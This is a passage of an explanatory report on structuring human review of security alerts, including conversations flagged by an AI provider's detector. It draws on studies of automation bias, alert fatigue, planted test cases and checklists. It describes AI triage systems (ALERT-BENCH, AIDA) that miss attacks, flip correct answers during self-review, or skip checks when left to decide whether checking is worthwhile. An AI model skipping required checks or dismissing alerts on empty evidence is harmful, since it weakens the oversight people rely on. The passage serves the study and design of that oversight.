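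False alarms from AI can also sway inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI wrongly marked a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% of the scans either way.

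Showing people an AI's findings doesn't necessarily save time. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements. The median review took 4.1 minutes with an AI judge's findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without them. The reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about errors in the product shown, although its precision was only 46% measured against labels from people who had not seen the findings.

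The form can reduce automation bias by hiding the detector's score and summary until the reviewer has recorded a threat type and a probability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people are less likely to over-rely on a recommendation if they are asked to decide before seeing it. In the hospital case, the reviewer would read the user's messages and write "preparation, possibly attempt" before seeing the detector's summary, "Attempted to exploit login page". The reviewer would then be more likely to notice that nothing in the messages showed an attempt. The form should keep the reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the detector's output, so that a later reader can see whether the reviewer changed their mind and why.

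Once the form reveals the score, the reviewer can adjust the starting estimate if alerts with such scores are real more often than others.

Disagreeing with the AI should also take no more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A form with an "accept" button beside an empty text box for objections would create this problem.

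### When people answer first and won't budge

A drawback of answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is that people become attached to their answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar result for cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. They made an identification, then an AI system gave them advice that contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants in both experiments had already committed to an answer, so their reluctance to change it may partly result from being asked first.

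When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the form could ask which fact accounts for the difference and where that fact appears in the original records. If the reviewer can't find one, a second person who has seen neither answer should review the alert. This would be too slow for every alert, but it is worth the time before a response that is hard to reverse, such as a police referral.

### Tiring of false alarms

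Constant false alarms can also lead to alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes: overload, when people have too much work to tell useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, when people stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested how false alarms affect people who sort security alerts. It analysed the decisions of 51 volunteers at a US university, who each judged 50 alerts about someone logging in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The table gives the median results.

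| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to judge all the alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group took about 40% longer and made many more unnecessary escalations, but did not miss significantly more threats.

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% reflects the second group's larger share of false alerts, not worse judgement. The first group escalated about a fifth of its false alerts. If the second group had handled its 7 real and 43 false alerts in the same way, it would have escalated about 6 real alerts and 9 false ones, so only 40% of its escalations would have been real. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms changed how people worked.

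An hour-long experiment can't show what happens after months of false alarms. Layman and Roden also note that in an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, people missed more malicious emails when about 99% of the messages were harmless. The AI provider's detector is closer to that level, since more than 98% of its alerts are false.

Dismissal is usually the easiest option for a tired reviewer. Many forms make this worse by requiring a full explanation for an escalation but only a click for a dismissal. The form should require a reason for both. A reason for dismissal should give the innocent explanation and link to a record that supports it, such as "authorised test, confirmed by the hospital's head of security at 11:20" rather than "nothing suspicious".

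Writing a separate reason for each of 5,000 false alerts would take reviewers about 83 hours at one minute each. One reason could cover a group of alerts with the same confirmed cause, such as an authorised scan, as long as it lists the machines involved and has an end date. Without those limits, it would become a blanket rule that attackers could use to avoid detection.

### Overlooking rare threats

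People miss what they are looking for more often when it rarely appears, even if they are not tired. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy showed people occasional bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right, but it also caused more false alarms.

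In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered extra screens with known targets through a search task. In one experiment, 32 students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. They found 68.0% of the targets without the extra screens and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The extra screens seem to have helped by making targets feel more common, rather than by teaching students through feedback.

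A security team can do the same by mixing known real cases into the alert queue. Airports similarly project images of guns or explosives into X-ray scans of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

The AI provider would need a lot of planted cases. Its detector produces 5,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. To make one alert in ten real, the provider would have to add 466:

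(90 + 466) ÷ (5,090 + 466) = 10%

That adds about 9% to the reviewers' work. A smaller number would still show how many known threats they miss, even if it did less to keep them alert.

The planted cases have to vary. In another of Becker's experiments, students searched for two kinds of target, but the researchers planted only one kind. The students got better at finding that kind but not the other. If the provider planted only cases of people planning to break into networks, its reviewers might get no better at spotting someone planning a shooting.

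Planted cases also need safeguards. The form should reveal that a case is planted as soon as the reviewer decides to escalate it, before anyone calls a hospital or the police. The provider must leave these cases out of its records of past alerts, or the next reviewer will think that 10% of alerts are real instead of 1.8%.

Planted cases may not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Most of this research also involves searching images, which is different from reading a conversation.

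The evidence row asks for a probability instead of a yes or no, which may also help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label medical data. Participants missed fewer rare cases when they gave probabilities, and when the cases used for feedback contained a more even mix of positives and negatives.

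### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Many organisations rate a threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The scores are easy to sort but can be badly misleading. The probabilities and losses below are invented.

| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Score | Probability | Loss if it happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker shuts down the hospitals' records for weeks | 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |
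| Someone defaces a public web page | 5 × 1 | 5 | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| A thief copies the files of a small department | 3 × 3 | 9 | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The rare catastrophe and the frequent nuisance have the same score, although the catastrophe's average loss is more than 100 times larger. The theft has the highest score, but its average loss is a tenth of the catastrophe's.

Multiplying the ratings treats an impact of 5 as five times as bad as an impact of 1, but in this example it is 100,000 times as bad. The ratings rank threats but do not measure how far apart they are. Adding the ratings does not help, because 1 + 5 and 5 + 1 are also equal. The form should record probability and harm separately, as the hospital form does, and combine them only through the response threshold.

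### Points that do add up

Reviewers can add up points within the evidence row, but only if the points reflect how strong each fact is as evidence. If the form gave one point for each warning sign and subtracted one for each reassuring fact, the hospital group's confirmation of a contract would count no more than the user's choice of a VPN.

A better system gives each fact a number of points based on its likelihood ratio:

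points = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Adding ten points then multiplies the odds by ten, and subtracting ten points divides them by ten. The same formula turns the starting odds into a starting score. The table repeats the calculation for the hospital alert, with the points rounded to whole numbers.

| What the reviewer learns | Points | Total | Probability from points | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
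| Nothing beyond the alert | −17 | −17 | 2% | 1.8% |
| The addresses belong to a real hospital | +13 | −4 | 28% | 26% |
| Independent logs contain connection attempts | +7 | +3 | 67% | 64% |
| The hospital group confirms the contract | −17 | −14 | 4% | 3.5% |

A reviewer without a calculator could get nearly the same answer from a printed list of such points. Repeated evidence should still get almost no points.

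### Answering separately, then judging the whole

No formula can cover everything in the form. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a way to combine structure with judgement in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They call it the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it for business decisions such as buying a company, and it has three parts:

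- Decide in advance which questions matter.
- Answer each question separately, from the facts that bear on it, without letting the other answers influence it.
- Discuss the final decision only after answering all the questions, unless one answer settles the matter.

The protocol is meant to counter first impressions, which form quickly and are slow to change. Someone who decides early that the hospital user is a thief may read the question about backups as sinister, the new computer as suspicious and the claim of permission as a lie. These readings then seem to support each other, although they all came from the same guess.

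Kahneman had tested part of this idea in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. He had them score six traits separately, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

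This result supports delaying intuition, but it also supports simple averaging, since the plain average beat the unstructured interview. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, however, advise against giving each question a fixed weight. They argue that executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition, which concerns whether people will use a method rather than whether it is accurate. They also argue that a formula may overlook how the answers interact.

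The protocol needs some changes for threat review. The checklist's rows measure different things, so averaging a probability, a deadline and a confidence level would be meaningless. An average made sense in the army because all six traits helped to predict the same thing. Some of the checklist's rows also depend on others. For example, the evidence row starts from the base rate in the past-cases row.

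The impact row is the easiest to separate from the others. One person could assess the possible harm without seeing the probability, while another assesses the evidence without reading about the worst case. The form would then compare the probability with the response threshold. The decision-maker could depart from the result but would have to write down what the calculation left out.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also recommend putting make-or-break questions first. For the hospital alert, the most important one is whether the hospital group authorised the test.

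The protocol has less evidence behind it than structured interviews do. The main example in the article is a venture capital firm whose members said the protocol saved time and improved several investments. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony acknowledge that measuring its effect will take years.

### Five AI methods that missed attacks

AI systems can make the same kinds of mistake as people, and more reasoning doesn't always help. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues introduced ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an AI system receives one security alert and must search a network's records before dismissing or escalating it. They used 1,247 alerts from a recording of a simulated four-day attack, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. All five methods in the table used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

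| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Reviews its first answer and revises it | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes checking questions, answers them and revises | 70.2% |

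The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the least text per alert. The method that missed the most attacks used more than six times as much text.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing, but an empty search is weak evidence of safety on its own. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The methods also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

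When models reviewed their own answers, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong answers but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly erred by escalating harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification mostly erred by dismissing attacks, so telling a model to be more cautious would not have fixed both. When Self-Refine changed an answer, it had usually found no new records and was reinterpreting the same evidence.

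### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several AI agents. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to an answer. A challenger sees the evidence and the answer, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. The judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough to justify closing the case.

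AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the five other methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. But attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, so a perfect system would have escalated nearly as many as AIDA did. Only about 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false.

The challenger and judge probably aren't the main reason for the low miss rate. Tsegai and colleagues removed some of the agents and ran the system on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack.

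| Agents used | Who decides | Attack alerts missed | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | Investigator | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | Challenger | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 |

The investigator missed no more attacks alone than with the other two agents. On the full set, the judge correctly overturned 31 of the investigator's answers, all of them harmless alerts that the investigator had wanted to escalate. The other two agents therefore seem to have prevented false escalations rather than misses. The low miss rate more likely came from instructing AIDA's investigator to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence, although the experiment did not test that rule separately.

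The clearest lesson from removing agents is that the challenger should not make the final decision, because false escalations rose from one to nine when it did. An agent whose job is to find problems will tend to find them, and the same may well be true of people.

The test was also narrow. All 1,247 alerts came from one attack scenario, and two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. The AI systems did not have this information, but in a real SOC the same rule often fires for both attackers and authorised testers.

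AIDA also missed one of the two alerts in which the attacker tried to gain greater control of a computer. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but missing one such attempt could matter more than missing dozens of scans.

In a smaller test on a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other because all three agents relied on the same incomplete search. Results also depended on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B missed more than 90% of the attacks with the same arrangement. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may need less help.

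An organisation should also tell an AI reviewer exactly what to check, because a reviewer that decides for itself whether checking is worthwhile may skip it completely. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI model reviewed financial summaries drafted by AI. Almost every review checked either all of the figures or none, depending on the error rate and costs given in the instructions.

### Explanations that a reviewer can test

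When the form reveals the AI's answer, how it explains that answer can affect what the reviewer does next. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Style | What the screen contained | Correct decisions | Average time |
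|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | A bar or colour for the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written rationale | Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

People read the written rationales fastest but sometimes accepted them uncritically, especially if they were new to the work. Counterfactuals took more effort but gave people something to check. A counterfactual for the hospital alert might read: "If the hospital group had confirmed the test, this alert would have low priority." The reviewer can then see which fact is missing. The difference between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was not statistically significant.

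The experiment was small, and each person saw only four alerts in each style. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment does not show that explanations help. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and so has a professional interest in such tools. The results are a reason to try counterfactual explanations, but not to expect 82% accuracy.

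### Who fills in which row

Security staff already prefer to give AI the routine work. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations who had used language models. The interviewees valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat information, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that people might miss by relying too much on AI. These are opinions rather than measurements, and some interviews date from early 2025, when models were much weaker.

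AI can investigate alerts as well as write reports. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a system that chooses searches, extracts evidence, summarises it and gives a verdict, which can be "uncertain". The system was significantly more accurate than the same models working without those steps, though the test used only one invented alert with two sets of logs. The part that gave the verdict received only the summary, so it could not take into account any important log entry the summary left out. A person who reads only an AI's summary can miss evidence in the same way.

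In the division below, AI collects and organises information, and a person makes the first judgement on the questions where a wrong AI suggestion could do the most harm.

| Row | What AI can draft | What a person should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type | Extra innocent explanations, after the person has listed their own | What would be happening if the alert were real |
| Past cases | A list of similar alerts, with checked and unchecked outcomes counted separately | Which kinds of case to compare, before seeing how they turned out |
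| Evidence | Facts linked to the original records, and a log of every search, including empty ones | How probable the threat is, before seeing the detector's score or the AI's verdict |
| Source | A timeline of logins, devices and linked accounts | Whether the evidence is strong enough to name anyone |
| Impact and its horizon | The people and systems affected, and how long past responses took | The worst credible harm and the deadline for a decision |
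| Response | Messages, the list of people to notify and the threshold calculation | What to do, and who is responsible for doing it |

In the hospital case, AI could have found the 12 earlier alerts, checked who owned the addresses and drafted the request to the hosting company within minutes. The reviewer would still have had to decide that the case depended on a phone call to the hospital group.

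People can't answer first on all 5,090 alerts. For routine cases, the provider could let AI dismiss an alert when it finds positive evidence of a harmless cause. People would investigate a random sample of those dismissals without knowing what the AI had decided. Any alert that might lead to a ban, a police referral or serious harm would go to a person from the start.

The provider can use its planted cases to check whether this division still works. Suppose AI alone finds 95% of the planted threats, reviewers alone find 80%, and reviewers who answer first and then see the AI's answer find 85%, all with the same number of false escalations. The reviewers would be rejecting too much good advice, and the provider should let AI answer more of the questions first. If AI alone found only 60%, the provider should give it less to decide. The provider would need to repeat the test whenever it changed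 the model, because the best division could change too.

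## Whether structured review improves judgement

Filling in a form like the hospital one takes time that a reviewer could spend on other alerts, so an organisation needs to know whether it leads to better decisions. The most direct evidence is a small experiment by Kersten and colleagues on their four-stage process for investigating security alerts. Analysts who used the process missed far fewer real threats.

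### Ten junior analysts and 200 alerts

The ten analysts were students who had just joined the Eindhoven SOC as interns, in two batches of five. The first batch had detailed training in the process and recorded a finding for every check. The second batch had only the SOC's usual training and worked in their own way.

Of the 200 alerts, 178 came from a real customer's network. Attacks there were too rare to study, so the researchers created the other 22 by replaying recorded traffic from ten malware attacks. They changed the internal network addresses so that the attacks seemed to involve the customer's machines.

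Each analyst decided which of 80 alerts to escalate. Two analysts from each group judged each alert. A senior analyst had separately labelled 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from the attacks, so each group had 100 scored decisions.

| | With the process | Without the process |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats escalated | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 29 of 44 (65.9%) |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 53 of 56 (94.6%) |
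| All correct decisions | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The groups differed only on real threats, where one group missed 5 and the other missed 15. Kersten and colleagues suggest that harmless alerts are easier to judge. An analyst can often dismiss a failed scan after seeing that the target never replied, but may need several facts to recognise an attack.

### What "2.5 times more likely" means

The paper's summary describes analysts who followed the process as "2.5 times more likely to produce an accurate assessment". This can't be literally true, because 2.5 times 82% is 205%. The figure compares odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones:

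- With the process: 92 ÷ 8 = 11.5
- Without the process: 82 ÷ 18 ≈ 4.6
- Odds ratio: 11.5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 2.5

Analysts were only 1.12 times as likely to be right with the process as without it (92 ÷ 82). After allowing for the type of alert, the researchers estimated that the process raised the odds of being right by 167%, to about 2.7 times as high. If the process had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

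An odds ratio makes an improvement look large when most answers are already right. The drop from 15 misses to 5 is easier to understand and matters more to a SOC.

### What else could explain the result

The researchers did not assign analysts to the groups at random, so the analysts in the first batch may have been better to begin with. Two of the five analysts in the second batch made 9 of its 15 misses, and the other three escalated 22 of their 28 real threats, or 79%. Kersten and colleagues found no significant differences between individual analysts, but each analyst made only 20 scored decisions, so the researchers could easily have failed to detect a difference.

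The first batch also had extra training, which might have helped even without the process. A senior analyst who helped design the process set the correct answers. This matters more for the 28 harmless alerts than for the 22 real threats, which came from known attacks.

The process may also have caused more false escalations than the table suggests. Over all 400 decisions in each group, analysts escalated 67 alerts with the process and 47 without it. Among the 300 unscored decisions in each group, they escalated 25 with the process and 15 without it. None of the unscored alerts came from the replayed attacks, so most of these escalations were probably false.

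That gap could be due to chance, but it would matter at the scale of the AI provider in the hospital case, whose detector produces 90 real alerts and 5,000 false ones. At these rates, the process would find about 20 more threats and cause about 170 more false escalations. Making eight or so extra investigations for each additional threat found is worthwhile if the threat is an intrusion into a hospital, but perhaps not if it is a minor breach of policy.

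The experiment did not measure how long the process took. Its alerts came from fixed rules, not AI, and all of its attacks involved malware. Real threats made up 11% of its alerts, compared with 1.8% of those from the provider's detector. An organisation that reviews AI-flagged conversations still has good reason to try a structured process, but should not expect the same improvement.

### Putting the process into software

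The Eindhoven team then built the process into the screen analysts use at work. The tool has a tab for each stage, ready-made searches and space for notes, and a light turns green when the analyst has ticked every box in a stage.

In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned cybersecurity students to work with or without the tool. Both groups had been trained in the process, so the experiment tested the tool rather than the process. The results cover 54 students, who each judged three alerts.

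| Alert | Correct with the tool | Correct without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A failed scan (harmless) | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| A real attack | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| A complicated but harmless event | 62.5% | 36.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed about 180 students to detect the largest one. Still, students with the tool did better on harmless alerts and worse on the attack, which is the reverse of the 2023 result.

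Eight students with the tool misjudged the attack, although five of them had correctly reported the key fact that the attacker connected to the victim's computer. The researchers suspect that some students did not know which events the SOC considered worth escalating. The hospital form includes a response threshold because a form can help people collect evidence but still leave them unsure what to do with it.

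The team also watched four working analysts use the tool. The analysts judged 36 of 40 alerts correctly. The tool contributed to one of the four mistakes because its ready-made search covered only the 30 minutes after the alert, and the analyst took the lack of activity in that period as a sign that the alert was harmless. A form with a fixed search period can mislead reviewers in the same way.

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) recorded what analysts looked at. Five analysts worked through 400 investigations in their own way, and a year later four others used the tool for 36.

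| Kind of evidence | Investigations without the tool | Investigations with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the alert's rule is specific and relevant | 53% | 100% |
| Earlier or related alerts | 48% | 89% |
| Logs and other context | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence of an attack | 58% | 86% |

Analysts with the tool gathered more kinds of evidence and needed fewer steps to investigate real attacks. But they sometimes kept searching after they had enough to dismiss a harmless alert. The study did not compare accuracy, so we can't tell whether the extra evidence led to better decisions. Its 200 original alerts have exactly the same mix of types as those in the 2023 experiment. The two studies may well share data, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

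Research in working SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI alert screening and found that only nine used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC. Extra checking steps do not always help AI reviewers. In the 6,235 investigations that Tsegai and colleagues ran, the most elaborate checking method missed the most attacks.

### Right decisions with wrong explanations

An analyst can make the right decision without understanding the alert. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was real and explain why. They made the right decision 60 times out of 72, but correctly explained only 22 of those decisions.

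In one case, a firewall rule allowed unusual traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly judged the alarm false, but only one explained why. Some admitted that they had judged it false only because the traffic seemed normal. That reasoning would fail if an attacker's traffic also seemed normal.

Many analysts complained that information was missing, though nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the SOC's list of equipment. The three best performers compared several log entries and checked them against that list. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

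These findings suggest that a form could help by showing reviewers where to look, but no group in the study used one. Some analysts may also have understood more than they had time to write down. The correct answer for one alarm is uncertain too. The paper's main table lists it as false, but a footnote classifies it as true because the computer should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54.

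### Structured judgement about violence

Psychologists have tested structured judgement for much longer, mainly for predicting whether a patient or offender will become violent. In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, such as past violence and drug use, then decides how they apply to the person being assessed. The assessor does not have to add up the ratings, so the method resembles the hospital form.

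*Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate Than Unstructured Judgments in Predicting Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending?* (Viljoen et al., 2025) combined 31 studies, covering more than 45,000 assessments, that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement. The tools' total scores predicted violence and other offending significantly better. This strongly supports assessing the same relevant factors each time, but gives weaker support to letting an assessor override the total.

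Better predictions do not necessarily prevent violence. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence and Reoffending?*, reviewed 73 studies and found mixed results. Professionals often did not follow the tools or use their findings to plan what to do next.

Two trials of structured risk assessment had different results. Abderhalden and colleagues studied 14 Swiss wards in *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008). Staff on some wards assessed new patients and had to consider preventive measures for those at high risk. On those wards, severe aggressive incidents fell by about 41% relative to the comparison wards. Troquete and colleagues ran a Dutch trial with 632 outpatients, reported in *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry* (2013). Structured assessment and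 joint care planning did not significantly reduce violent or criminal incidents.

This may be because ward staff can act on a warning within hours, while outpatient staff see a patient only occasionally. For threat review, this suggests that filling in the checklist's evidence row accurately will do little good if nobody has the time or authority to carry out the response.

### A structured method that failed to help

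Analysis of competing hypotheses, the formal method behind the list of explanations for the hospital alert, has done poorly in experiments. The analyst draws a grid of explanations and evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people looking only for evidence that supports their first guess.

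Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

A related analysis by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), found that analysts without the method were slightly more accurate. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability and again found no advantage from the method.

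A likely weakness of the grid is that it records whether evidence fits an explanation but not how strongly. In the hospital case, the user's messages contained a real hospital's addresses. A training exercise could also include real addresses, so an analyst might mark them as "consistent" with both an exercise and an intrusion. They would then not help the analyst choose between the two, although they are much more likely to appear in an intrusion. Counting the evidence against each explanation also ignores the base rate.

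Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the answers of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A provider could easily copy this by asking two or three reviewers for separate estimates before they discuss the case. Listing explanations still helps reviewers decide what to ask next, but they should not use the list to reach the verdict.

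### Why surgical checklists gave different results

The best-known checklist experiment took place in operating theatres. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and asking about allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist.

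*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, but found almost no change. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) used a stronger design, in which surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order. This let the researchers separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time.

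| Study | Deaths before → after | Complications before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight countries | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Norway | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

The Ontario changes and the fall in Norwegian deaths were not statistically significant. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals also introduced the checklist with local teams in a closely observed project, while hospitals across Ontario adopted it under government pressure. In before-and-after studies, researchers can also mistake other improvements for the effect of a checklist.

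The Ontario study's margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but it is very unlikely to have halved deaths across Ontario. A provider should be similarly cautious about expecting a form to repeat the results of a project run by the form's inventors.

These studies suggest that structure helps most when it makes people take a useful step they would otherwise skip. Junior analysts in Eindhoven often stopped after one fact, so a process that made them look for more could help. Structure adds little when it is a checklist reminder for a surgical team that already confirms every patient's identity, or a grid that an analyst fills in carefully but that ignores the strength of the evidence.

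### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say that people soon tick boxes without doing the work, and this can happen. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that staff had always completed the checklist before the first incision, but no team completed every item, and the average team did 4 of the 13.

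A low completion rate may explain some disappointing results, but a hospital that looks only at its own records wouldn't notice it, because a tick is poor evidence that someone did the check. Disappointing results at such a hospital therefore don't show that checklists cannot work.

A threat-review form can ask for details that reviewers can get only by doing the check. For example, instead of a tick box for "original messages read", it can ask for a link to the message that best supports an innocent explanation, which requires the reviewer to open the conversation. A manager can then compare a few completed forms with the system's access records to find reviewers who cited logs they never opened.

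Long forms make the problem worse. If an entry has not affected the decision, the response or a later review in several hundred cases, the organisation should consider removing it. The exception is an entry that guards against a rare disaster, such as the name of the person who must cancel a police call. Reviewers could use a short form for routine alerts and the full one for cases that might lead to a ban, a police referral or serious harm.

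### Testing the form with planted cases

An organisation can test its own form by giving it to some reviewers, chosen at random, and not to others. If everyone will eventually use it, teams can start in random order, as the Norwegian surgical departments did. Both groups need the same amount of training, or the organisation will not know whether the form or the training helped.

Planted cases show how many real threats each group catches. To make them, the provider could take past conversations that turned out to involve real plans and change the names, dates and targets, much as the Eindhoven researchers changed network addresses. It should plant harmless cases too, because a form that made people escalate everything would catch every planted threat.

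The number of cases needed depends on how much the form helps. The table gives the approximate number of planted threats each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Threats caught without the form | Threats caught with the form | Planted threats needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 89% | 50 |
| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 80% | 85% | 900 |

These figures assume that the decisions are independent. Fifty decisions by two people provide less evidence than fifty by 25 people, because one weak reviewer can affect half the results. A small team may be able to detect only a large improvement.

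The organisation should grade the reasons as well as the decisions, since the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study would have looked much better if judged on decisions alone. It can also test the same reviewers over time. In *A Test Tool to Evaluate the Skill Sets of Tier-1 Security Analysts*, Radu, Kersten and colleagues (2025) designed separate tests for recruitment, the end of training and three months into the job. These tests are a useful model, but they are not yet proven because only three trainees tried them.

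Asking reviewers whether they like the form is no substitute for measuring their accuracy. In *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 144 students to an old or redesigned version of a SOC training exercise. Students who used the new version finished faster and enjoyed it more, but learned about the same amount. A form that is quicker and more pleasant to use is similarly worth having, but it may not make reviewers more accurate.

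### Double review and random checks

Planted cases test only the threats that someone thought to plant. Double review and random checks can reveal others.

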